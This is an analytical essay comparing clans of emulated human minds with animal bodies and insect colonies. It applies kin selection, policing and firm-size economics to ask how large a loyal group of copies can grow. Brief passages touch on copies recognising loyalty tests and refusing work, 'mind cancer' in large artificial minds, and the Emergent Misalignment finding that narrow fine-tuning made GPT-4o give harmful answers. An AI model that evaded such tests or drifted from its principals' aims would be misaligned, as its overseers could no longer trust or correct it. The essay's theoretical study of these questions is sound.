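Even between clones, whose relatedness is 1, Hamilton's rule favors helping only when *B* > *C*. An adult armadillo digs up insects alone and has little to offer a sister, so *B* is close to zero. An aphid in a gall lives with her whole family in a small chamber with food in the walls and an entrance that a few soldiers can block. The wasps in a brood have one caterpillar to eat and cannot leave until they finish it. In both the aphids and the wasps, the defenders protect something valuable that all the clones share. West and colleagues find two kinds of benefit, safety in a group and the greater efficiency of working together, in the histories of both insect societies and many-celled bodies.

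Fisher told the University of Oxford that some organisms gain from being many-celled only at certain stages of their lives, and never become permanently many-celled because living as single cells is so useful the rest of the time. Slime moulds fit this description. An amoeba does better alone while there are bacteria to eat, and building a stalk is worthwhile only when it is starving. This may do more to explain why slime mould groups never became single organisms than their being 2% short of clonal.

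In Ratcliff's experiments, both sets of yeast lines formed clonal clusters and faced the same daily selection for size, but their environment affected how large they grew. The lines that lived without oxygen became about 20,000 times larger, while those that competed for scarce oxygen became only about six times larger. Almost no oxygen reaches cells deep inside a big cluster, so in the lines that depended on it, growing larger starved the cells in the middle.

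According to West and colleagues, no benefit, however large, can replace relatedness in the second step. In many bird and mammal species whose females mate with several males, individuals help one another raise young, but none of these species has evolved colonies whose members cannot breed alone. A helper whose siblings are worth less to her than her own young may stay for years because the territory is good, but if a better one becomes vacant nearby, she leaves and breeds.

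## Which biological lessons carry over to copied minds

Like an animal's body, a copy-clan consists of clones descended from one founder. Most of the mechanisms that would hold a clan together have a counterpart in a body or an insect colony, though some counterparts are much closer than others.

| In a copy-clan | Nearest counterpart | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved template | Cells that become eggs and sperm | Only changes made here reach later generations | Any running copy can become a template |
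| Task copies | Body cells, sterile workers | They work and leave no descendants | Saving one makes her fertile |
| Reset | Growing from a single cell | All members start out alike | A reset undoes changes, while an egg passes them on |
| Loyalty tests | Policing | They stop cheats from multiplying | The clan acts before any real offence |
| Value drift | Mutation | It builds up with time and can start a disloyal line | It comes from learning |
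| Stolen copy | Parasitic clone | It multiplies at the clan's expense | The thief benefits and the copy doesn't |

Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, distinguish a living unit's physiological component, which keeps it alive and growing, from its evolutionary component, which varies and passes the variation on. A bacterium has both. A mule has only the physiological component, since it lives but leaves no offspring. A virus has only the evolutionary component, since it can do nothing without a host. In a bee colony, the workers supply the physiological component, and the queen and drones supply the evolutionary one. Judith's archived state is like the virus, because it can be copied indefinitely but does nothing until a computer runs it. Her task copy is like the mule, because it runs but leaves no copies of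 itself.

A task copy's sterility is much easier to undo than a mule's. Anyone who saves the copy while she is running has a new template as complete as the original. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke 2023) describes Boomsma's view that a new kind of organism begins when helpers commit irreversibly to helping, as a worker ant does by growing up unable to mate. Task copies never reach that point, because all that separates them from the template is permission to write to the archive, which a bribed technician could quickly grant.

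A reset resembles the single-cell stage in an animal's life, but an egg carries any new mutations in the cell that produced it. Each generation therefore differs slightly from the last, and selection can act on the differences between bodies. A clan that resets to Sunday's state gets the same Judith every time, so it neither decays nor adapts. Shulman's training scheme is a closer match, because one changed mind becomes the ancestor of all the others. But the trainees would know that the best scorer becomes that ancestor, so they would have something to compete for, unlike the other cells in an embryo that sets its egg cells aside early.

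Honeybee policing acts only after cheats have laid their eggs. A clan's staged bribes come before any real offence, so they are more like the screening of young immune cells in the thymus. This organ exposes the cells to samples of the body's own proteins and kills those that react strongly, before they enter the bloodstream. It misses some, and they can cause autoimmune disease. West and colleagues doubt that policing often becomes complete, because the benefit of suppressing more cheating tends to level off. A clan would have the same problem, since each further cut in the possible betrayal rate takes much more testing.

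The comparison between stolen copies and Cape honeybees is the weakest. The Cape honeybees that invade other hives are parasites themselves, whereas a stolen Judith thinks she is working for her own firm while the thief keeps her earnings. Slave-making ants are a closer match. They raid other colonies for pupae, and the workers that emerge in the raiders' nest do the feeding and cleaning they would have done at home. Cape honeybees are a better match for a copy who escapes and starts copying herself on the clan's machines.

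### Why learning is not mutation

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a body loses little by repairing them apart from the energy and materials the repair uses. But value drift is a by-product of learning, which the clan wants. The longer Judith spends getting better at her job, the more likely it is that her loyalties have shifted.

Cells in a body can specialize without this problem. A liver cell and a nerve cell do different work with almost the same DNA because they switch on different genes, and their work doesn't change the DNA. Hanson doubts that a mind keeps its values in a small, separate part. If he is right, an emulated brain has no protected store like DNA, and some of the connections that change when Judith learns to negotiate may also help make her loyal. This is probably the most serious mismatch with biology for Shulman, whose superorganism works best if its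 members have different skills but want exactly the same things.

A changed copy can also become the next template, so clans inherit acquired traits. Animals mostly don't, because mutations in a body's working cells die with the body. Suppose each round of training lasts 500 hours and the chance of drift is 1% per week of running time. Any one trainee then has about a 3% chance of having changed by the end of a round. If the clan always promotes the top scorer without checking her loyalties, the chance that the template has changed reaches about 30% after 12 rounds, and every copy made from a changed template inherits the change.

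Attitudes can also spread without copying. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, points out that culture passes between people who aren't kin as well as from parent to child, which makes it faster and less accurate than genetic inheritance. Microbes that live inside other species and pass only from a host to its young can multiply only by helping the host to breed. West and colleagues cite evidence that bacteria in several lineages lost the ability to spread between hosts when they changed from parasites into helpful partners. Like a microbe that can spread between hosts, a grievance that one Judith can talk the others into doesn't have to benefit the clan. It would probably spread faster among Judiths than among strangers, because an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade the next, though a reset would remove it.

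### Copies who can foresee and refuse

Carmel reports that some critics reject the idea that human societies are turning into organisms because people are too flexible, too aware of their situation and too attached to their freedom to become parts of one. Emulations would share these qualities. Foresight helps the clan when Judith agrees to terms before the copying, or admits that she wouldn't keep them, but hurts it when she recognises a test, holds out for retirement or persuades nine fellow copies to stop work.

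Being able to recognise close relatives can also turn a possible conflict into a real one. When a queen bee has mated with several males, a worker would do better genetically by raising new queens from among her full sisters than from among her half-sisters. According to Bourke, no actual conflict follows, because workers can't tell the two apart well enough. Copies could tell their branches of the clan apart. Each Judith remembers whether she spent last year in litigation or in shipping law, so she could favour her own branch even if the clan hid its records of who descends from whom.

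Human brains evolved among relatives who were rarely clones. Only about four births in a thousand produce identical twins, so natural selection had little opportunity to shape how people treat someone who shares all their genes, and none to shape how they treat someone who also shares all their memories. Soldier aphids evolved among neighbours who were mostly clones, but a person's emulated copies would inherit no comparable instinct to die for one another. Identical twins do cooperate more than fraternal twins, but most of them want their own careers and houses.

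Selection on emulations would have to work with attitudes that some people already have, such as a soldier's devotion or an unusual lack of concern about being replaced. It would also have to work quickly, because Hanson forecasts only 12 to 24 doublings of the emulation economy, while multicellular groups can take hundreds of generations to appear in laboratory experiments. Deliberate training could be faster, if it works.

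In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson also predicts that emulations who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will feel that they are the same person, while copies who openly disagree will tend to see each other as different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasize their members' shared mental style and early memories over their recent opinions. Caplan replied that if emulations are as robot-like as he expects, they will belong to their owners' teams and have no reason to form clans.

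### What relatedness would mean

Biologists define relatedness by shared genes, but the definition can be extended to any attitude that copying passes on. Let *p* be the share of all emulations who hold the attitude, and *q* the share among those a holder tends to help. Relatedness for that attitude is *r* = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). It is 1 if everyone a holder helps shares the attitude, and 0 if they share it no more often than emulations in general.

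Suppose the attitude is a willingness to pay a stranded clan member's hardware bill. If 95% of Judiths still have it and the others have drifted, while only 20% of all emulations have it, *r* among Judiths is 0.94. If the attitude then spreads through other clans until 90% of all emulations have it, *r* among Judiths drops to 0.5, although no Judith has changed. If Judiths replace everyone else, *r* is zero, because a Judith who helps a random Judith is then no more likely than chance to help someone who shares her attitude. Similarly, the slime mould amoebae that evolved to cheat in the laboratory were closely related by descent but not at the genes that affected cheating.

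Two copies can also be more closely related for one attitude than for another. If they split a year ago, *r* might be close to 1 for their sense of humour and 0.6 for their loyalty. Similarly, *Multicellularity in animals* notes that genes in an animal cell's nucleus can conflict with genes outside it, because the two are inherited differently.

Relatedness in this sense helps to predict which attitudes will spread, but not how two particular copies will treat each other. Two Judiths who both want the same partnership can have an *r* of 1 for every attitude and still be rivals. Their behaviour depends on *w*, the weight each gives to the other's gains compared with her own. A copy will help if *w* times the benefit exceeds the cost, which is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of *r*. Among aphids, selection has had time to bring behaviour roughly into line with relatedness. In a new copy of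 Judith, made at 46, *w* depends on how she feels about her double, which could change after a single insult.

*w* can also be high when *r* is low. *Superorganism* (2012), a short wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, allows for a superorganism made up of scans of many different people, strangers devoted to a common goal. Under selection, their devotion would last only if it led to more copies of them.

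Conflict is easier to define for copies than relatedness is. Bourke says that parties are in conflict when different outcomes would be best for each of them, and for emulations one can ask which outcome each copy would choose. He distinguishes conflicts from trade-offs. A body has to divide its resources between survival and reproduction, but its cells have no conflict over this because they are clones and the same division is best for all of them. In a loyal clan, dividing resources between training and new copies might likewise be a trade-off that every Judith would settle in the same way. Deciding which Judith gets the training is a conflict unless they have stopped caring which of them it is.

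### Whether a clan or a superorganism is an individual

The table applies West and colleagues' two tests for whether a group has become a new individual, mutual dependence and a lack of conflict. It lists dependence for survival separately from dependence for reproduction, because a clan could control one without the other.

| Group | Members can't multiply outside it? | Members need one another to survive? | Little conflict inside? |
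|---|---|---|---|
| The cells of an animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson's clan, with members free to copy themselves | No | No | Partly |
| Hanson's clan, with one central archive | While the archive is secure | No | Partly |
| Hanson's work team, copied as a whole | No | Only for the job | Mostly |
| Shulman's superorganism, with one archive and regular resets | While the archive is secure | No | Yes, by definition |

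None of the groups of emulations passes all three tests, and all do badly on dependence. West and colleagues count only dependence inside the group, since a lion needs zebras to eat but nobody considers them one organism, so the hardware and electricity that a clan buys from others don't count. A Judith who leaves her clan is still a complete person with a profession, and her file is enough to found the clan again. Shulman's superorganism is much like a colony of social aphids, which has little internal conflict but whose founder can go on breeding without the soldiers.

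A clan could create dependence artificially by encrypting every saved state, so that none would start without a key held jointly by many members. But unlike a skin cell's dependence on the body, this dependence could end if a thief stole the key or members agreed to share it.

Bourke separates transitions among relatives, which produced animals and ant colonies, from those between unrelated partners, such as the merger of two microbes that led to cells with nuclei. Hanson's work teams are closer to the second kind, because a copied team consists of people from several clans who earn more copies by working well together. Their interests would largely coincide if they could multiply only in this way, but each clan also places its members elsewhere, so Judith's line can do well even if her team fails.

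Biologists disagree about how to test whether a group counts as an organism. *Contextual organismality* describes one approach that plots groups by their levels of cooperation and conflict, and another that requires selection between groups to have eliminated selection within them. A clan that always resets to one archived state would pass the second test more cleanly than an animal does, since an animal's cells can still turn cancerous. The paper also cites a warning by Ratnieks and Reeve against treating "superorganism" as an all-or-nothing category. A clan might well act as a single borrower while its members compete over who becomes the next template.

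Carmel applies looser tests of size, specialisation and inseparability, and suggests that human society may already be turning into a higher-level individual. Over 12,000 years, the largest political units have grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and the number of occupations from between two and four to several thousand. By these tests, the whole economy of emulations is a better candidate than any one clan, since a clan of lawyers couldn't build its own computers. But clans divide labour between members who reproduce and members who don't, and Carmel finds no human society that does this, even among billions of people. In bodies and insect colonies, this is the first division of labour, and it appears in groups of hundreds. Judith's clan would have it as soon as the firm started its first task copy.

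## What limits the size of a group of like-minded copies

A blue whale has a few thousand times as many cells as a person, and they all descend from one egg. So clones can form enormous groups that hold together, at least when the members are cells. Shulman thinks emulations could do something similar. He expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market, and describes how several of them might combine into a single world government. Hanson sees no reason to expect loyal groups much larger than today's firms. He thinks contracts would achieve most of what loyalty does, and gives reasons why loyalty gets harder to sustain as a group grows.

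### Specialists against one template

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that making every copy from one central emulation hurts innovation, because there may be no way to merge what the copies learn at different tasks, and the best all-rounder may do worse at each task than a specialist.

Suppose a law firm is considering four people for copying. The table gives their output in three branches of law, on a scale where an ordinary lawyer scores 100.

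| Template | Contracts | Litigation | Tax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Anna | 135 | 90 | 90 | 105 |
| Boris | 90 | 135 | 90 | 105 |
| Chloe | 90 | 90 | 135 | 105 |

A firm that may copy only one of Judith, Anna, Boris and Chloe should choose Judith. But if three rival clans copy Anna, Boris and Chloe, and each works only in its own branch, each produces 23% more per hour in that branch than Judith's clan does. With hardware at $5 an hour, the output of an ordinary worker's hour costs Judith's clan $4.55 and the specialists $3.70. In a subsistence economy the specialists can charge $4 for that output, and at that price Judith's clan can't pay its hardware rent.

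Judith still wins work that mixes the branches closely, because three specialists would each have to read the file. On a case that would take an ordinary lawyer 30 hours, divided equally among the branches, she needs about 27 hours and the specialists need 22 in total, not counting the two extra readings. She therefore needs fewer hours than they do if the file takes more than about two and a half hours to read.

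Training widens the gap. If a round of 500 hours makes a lawyer 2% better at the branch she practises, 30 rounds make a specialist 81% better. Judith, dividing the same rounds among three branches, improves by 22% in each. Her clan could give her 30 rounds in every branch, since it can spread the cost over all her copies. At 12 hours a day, that would take about ten years, which is feasible. But the US government's classification lists 867 detailed occupations, and 30 rounds in each would take her about 3,000 years. Hanson suspects that an emulation might lose the ability to learn long before then, and she would forget her earlier training in any case.

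The objection is strong against a clan with one archived state, but Shulman's scheme doesn't require that. It takes new snapshots after a copy has learned something useful, and a clan could keep a snapshot for each trade. The clan would then need to keep the snapshots loyal to the same aims, and Hanson's other objections apply to that requirement.

### Shared values in small and large groups

Hanson observes that successful systems in evolution and in human organisations often enforce much loyalty and value sharing on small scales but much less on large ones. A single brain has more integrated values than a family or a species, and a team or firm has more than a nation. He infers that sharing values is hard, and harder on larger scales. If it were worth more effort than we now spend on it, he argues, groups that share values should be a bit larger than they are today, but far short of including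 everybody.

This evidence is weak for copies because large groups of people or animals normally have more varied members than small ones, so we can't tell whether size or variety weakens shared values. A million fresh copies of Judith agree as closely as two do. The whale is some evidence that size alone doesn't break up a group, though its cells don't have opinions.

Argentine ants are another partial exception. *Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002) describes one colony that stretched for 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. Workers from opposite ends accepted each other but fought workers from a second, smaller supercolony in Spain. The ants seem to recognise one another by similar chemical labels on their bodies. They live together peacefully, but ants in Italy never have to coordinate with ants in Portugal. If copies are like this, a clan could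 become very large without internal fighting and still be unable to carry out a plan that involved all of it.

Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation would agree more easily. But he expects training to have a natural efficient scale, covering some range of tasks, and sees no particular reason for it to produce much more coordination on larger scales. On his account, copies trained as contract lawyers might form a loyal group, but their loyalty wouldn't extend to the engineers who maintain the computers.

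### The cost of keeping many lines in agreement

Hanson warned that finding and removing differences in values could be costly in a large system. For a clan, the cost depends on how many of its copies learn separately. Suppose a clan spends $200,000 a year testing each saved state it uses, which pays for 10,000 staged scenes. If its million members all start from ten saved states and never run for long, the clan spends $2 million on tests and $43.8 billion on hardware. With one state for each of the 867 occupations, the tests cost $173 million, or 0.4% of the hardware bill. If all million members keep learning on their own, testing them costs more than four times as much as running them.

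So a clan could grow without limit at little extra cost per member, provided it kept the number of separately trained lines small. But each new line also adds a chance of failure. If the tests miss something serious in one line in a hundred, a clan with ten lines has about a 90% chance of having no bad line, while a clan with 867 lines would have eight or nine bad ones on average.

Animals face a similar problem, since larger ones have more cells that could turn cancerous. Zachary Compton and colleagues found in *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) that tumours are only slightly more common in large species than in small ones. Large animals must therefore have better defences. Elephants, for example, carry about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. A clan in Hanson's scenario would have a year or two to develop comparable defences,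 which took evolution millions of years.

A clan also has to decide which differences to remove. After a year of trials, the litigators may have become combative, and the tax advisers may have become cautious. A tester who compared both lines with the original Judith would find that neither wants quite what she wanted. But the lawyers are good at their jobs partly because of those changes, so correcting them might make them worse lawyers.

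A clan doesn't have to compare every line with every other line. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that *n* units dealing directly with one another need *n*(*n* − 1) links, while a central office needs only *n*. For 867 lines, that is 750,822 links versus 867. The clan could check every line against one archived founder, but any mistake in the founder's values would then become the standard for all of them.

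### Sameness as a weakness

Copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes, so a clan's judgement improves very little as it grows. Suppose the clan has to forecast next year's freight rates, and each Judith's forecast is typically wrong by 10%. If any two Judiths' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average forecast of a million Judiths is still wrong by about 9%. The average forecast of ten lawyers from different clans, each as accurate as a Judith but with a correlation of only 0.2 between their errors, would be wrong by about 5%. A clan can buy forecasts from outsiders, but to benefit from them it would have to believe them even when every Judith disagreed.

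A large clan is also a more profitable target for thieves. If it costs a thief $50 million to find a deception that works on Judith, and he can take $1,000 from each copy it fools, he profits only if she has more than 50,000 copies. The clan can spread the cost of its defences over all its copies, but it still has to find every weakness.

Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, describes a similar process that biologists call "frequency-dependent selection". When one species does very well, the others gain more by evolving to counter it, which reduces its advantage. He gives this as one reason why the sea contains many kinds of plankton rather than one dominant kind, even though plankton compete fiercely in what looks like a uniform environment. Uniformity can also make a population vulnerable to disease. In 1845, many Irish farmers grew a single variety of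 potato, the Lumper, from pieces of the previous year's tubers, so their plants were clones and blight destroyed them together.

### Why firms stop growing

Economists have spent decades on the related question of why companies don't keep growing until one does everything. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) first asked why companies exist when people could buy everything they need from one another. He answered that using the market costs money, because buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A manager who can give instructions avoids much of this. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

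In Coase's account, the costs of organising work inside a firm rise partly because an owner with too many transactions to organise stops putting resources to their best use, which would happen even with an honest, devoted staff. Later economists added conflicts of interest, a problem that copies might solve. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), noted that it is hard to tell who contributed what to joint work, so each person has a reason to slack and somebody has to be paid to watch.

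Oliver Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), showed how small losses accumulate in a hierarchy. Suppose each manager supervises seven people and 10% of what the top wants is lost at each level. A firm with three levels below the top has 343 workers at the bottom, who carry out 73% of what the top wants. With six levels it has about 118,000, who carry out 53%. The larger firm gets 27% less from each worker, so it loses to the smaller one unless size brings a large saving. If devoted copies cut the loss to 2% a level, the larger firm would be only 6% behind, and a 10% saving from size would put it ahead.

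Devotion probably wouldn't prevent all of the loss. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people badly distorted a story as they passed it from one to the next, though they had no motive to. Judiths might do better than strangers because they phrase things similarly, but they would still leave out what they thought was unimportant.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied the economics of firm size to companies staffed by artificial minds. He argued that coordination costs among humans grow faster than the number of people, and that companies stop growing when those costs cancel out the advantages of size. If all the workers shared the chief executive's aims, he argued, almost all the costs that come from differences in values would disappear. He added that merged monopolies can sell to each other at cost. For example,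 if a survey costs $5 to produce, adds $20 to the value of a legal case and sells for $30, the lawyers won't buy it, and $15 of value is lost. If the lawyers and the survey's producer belonged to one group, the lawyers could get it for $5 and would order it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a similar argument about an AI project ahead of its rivals. Bureaucracy, self-interested staff and leaked trade secrets offset the advantages of size in human organisations. The parts of an AI system needn't have preferences of their own, so the system would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

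Williamson returned to the subject in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), asking why a large company couldn't buy its rivals, leave them to run as before, and step in only where joint action would help. Such a company should never do worse than the separate companies did. He thought the plan fails because head office can't be trusted to interfere only when it should, and because managers who no longer own the business work less hard for it. Neither reason applies to copies with the same aims. A clan of devoted Judiths could absorb firm after firm in this way, at least until nobody at the centre could tell where stepping in would help.

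That last limit comes from knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much of what planners need to know is local, fleeting or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a head office and two local managers, each with an asset such as a café. They conclude that if local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, she should own the café, because ownership gives her a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. They expect advanced AI to make such knowledge transferable and to handle more of it than a human head office could. They predict this would lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and managers with less independence, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this.

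Emulations fit only part of this model. A Judith who manages a café has tacit knowledge, as a human manager does, and the Judith at head office can't consider more facts at once than a human can. But in the model, the manager owns the café because she is self-interested. A Judith devoted to her clan would learn the neighbourhood's tastes anyway, so the clan could own every café and still leave decisions to the Judith managing each one. The need for local knowledge therefore limits how much a large group can decide centrally, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a limit on the group's size.

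### Cheaper communication

Easier communication helps firms trade with each other as well as coordinate internally. Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* gives the internet as an example. Once websites and email made it easier to find prices and agree contracts, companies such as Apple, Dell and Nike outsourced work and organised global supply chains. By Coase's reasoning, groups of emulations might be smaller if emulations can check each other's reputations and sign contracts instantly.

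George Baker and Thomas Hubbard separated the two effects in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003). They studied American companies between 1987 and 1997, when lorries were getting on-board computers. Some features showed how drivers drove, and where these spread, companies tended to carry more goods in their own lorries. Other features helped dispatchers match lorries with loads, and these pushed companies towards hiring outside carriers. Loyal copies are like the first kind of feature because they reduce the need to watch people, while faster messages and better records are more like the second. An economy of emulations would have both, so it isn't obvious whether groups would grow or shrink.

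Millidge expects artificial minds to outgrow human organisations. He argues that ancient Egypt never became a world empire, even though each conquest supplied the means for the next, because the pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An artificial mind could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it by passing thoughts directly. Without these problems, he suggests, groups of minds might grow as dramatically as living things did when single cells formed bodies.

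His description fits AI systems better than emulations. If the pharaoh were an emulation, the copy who led the army would have all his ambition and would know exactly how the one at home planned to deal with rebels. To stay loyal to each other, the two copies would have to care about the same outcome, not just have the same character.

Millidge points out that a mind spread over a large region thinks slowly, because signals can't travel faster than light. One that filled a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines around a star, might have one thought every few minutes. For emulations, the delay matters at much smaller distances. At a thousand times human speed, a Judith who sends a question to the other side of the Earth waits more than two minutes of her own time for the answer, even if the reply is instant. Millidge also expects some members of a large mind to start reproducing for themselves,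 which he calls "mind cancer". How fast distant parts diverge would then limit how large a group can grow while keeping common values, and a sensible group wouldn't send out a colony that it expected to become a rival.

He is unsure whether everything will end in a single mind or whether minds will behave like slime moulds, joining for some purposes and dispersing again. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also appeal to earlier evolutionary transitions, but they consider the idea of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong.

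### Joining minds

If copies could pool what they had learned, the argument for using specialists instead of a single template would fail, and a larger clan would learn faster. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola argue that this might be possible by connecting brains instead of combining files. Each person would have an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Two people whose extensions were connected might at first only communicate better. With enough connections, their minds might merge, like a reversal of the split-brain operation, which treats epilepsy by cutting the roughly 200 million fibres between the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola also think people might share memories without merging permanently.

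Two Judiths would be good candidates for joining, since each part of one brain has a counterpart in the other. But joined minds have to keep running at the same time and near each other. A signal takes roughly ten milliseconds to cross between the halves of a human brain. The same delay between two joined minds would allow a distance of about 3,000 kilometres at ordinary speed, and about three kilometres at a thousand times human speed. Joining might therefore make one very capable mind in one building, but it wouldn't unite a clan spread around the world.

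Combining files would be more useful. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested that a clan short of money might merge a copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting them, but didn't know whether this was feasible. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes AI companies in which the unspoken knowledge of millions of copies spreads to all of them intact. Small versions of this already work with artificial neural networks. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of one network on different image-recognition tasks and recorded how each copy's connections had changed. Adding several sets of changes to the original produced one network that could do all the tasks, though somewhat less well than the specialists, and the gap grew as they added more tasks.

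This result counts against Hanson's view that merging may be very hard, since it shows that separate changes to a common starting point can sometimes be added together. It is only weak evidence about people, because those networks learned to label pictures, while two copies of Judith might have incompatible memories of the same day or opposite opinions of a client.

### Specialised lines with one set of goals

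A clan could try to get both advantages by training a separate line for each trade and keeping every line loyal to the founder's aims. If specialising makes a lawyer 23% more productive, the gain is worth about $10,000 a year per member, so a line of 20 or more could pay for $200,000 of annual tests. Each line would supply its best copy as the next template for that trade, and the tests would compare her loyalties with the founder's.

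This depends on whether someone can learn a trade without changing what she wants. Hanson doubts it, and one result from AI research gives him some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code. But the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. If minds like Judith's are similar, whether a litigator who learns to bluff becomes less honest in general may depend on why she thinks she is bluffing, which a clan could influence by explaining each job well.

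An emulated mouse that could learn would be enough to test this. Researchers could train copies of it on different tasks, check whether the copies' other preferences had shifted, and try adding together the changes from training. If preferences stayed the same through years of varied training, Shulman's large superorganism would become much more plausible. If they shifted a little with every skill, a clan would have to choose between retraining its lines, which loses skill, and tolerating their differences.

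Tolerating them would turn the clan into something like a federation. The lines would have their own interests and would need rules for dividing the clan's money, probably much like Hanson's contracts. Even lines with the same aims would disagree about how to achieve them, since a Judith who has spent a year in court will tend to think the clan needs more litigators. A federation would also keep the founder's blind spots, because every line begins as Judith. Recruiting Anna, Boris and Chloe would help, but their aims have always differed.
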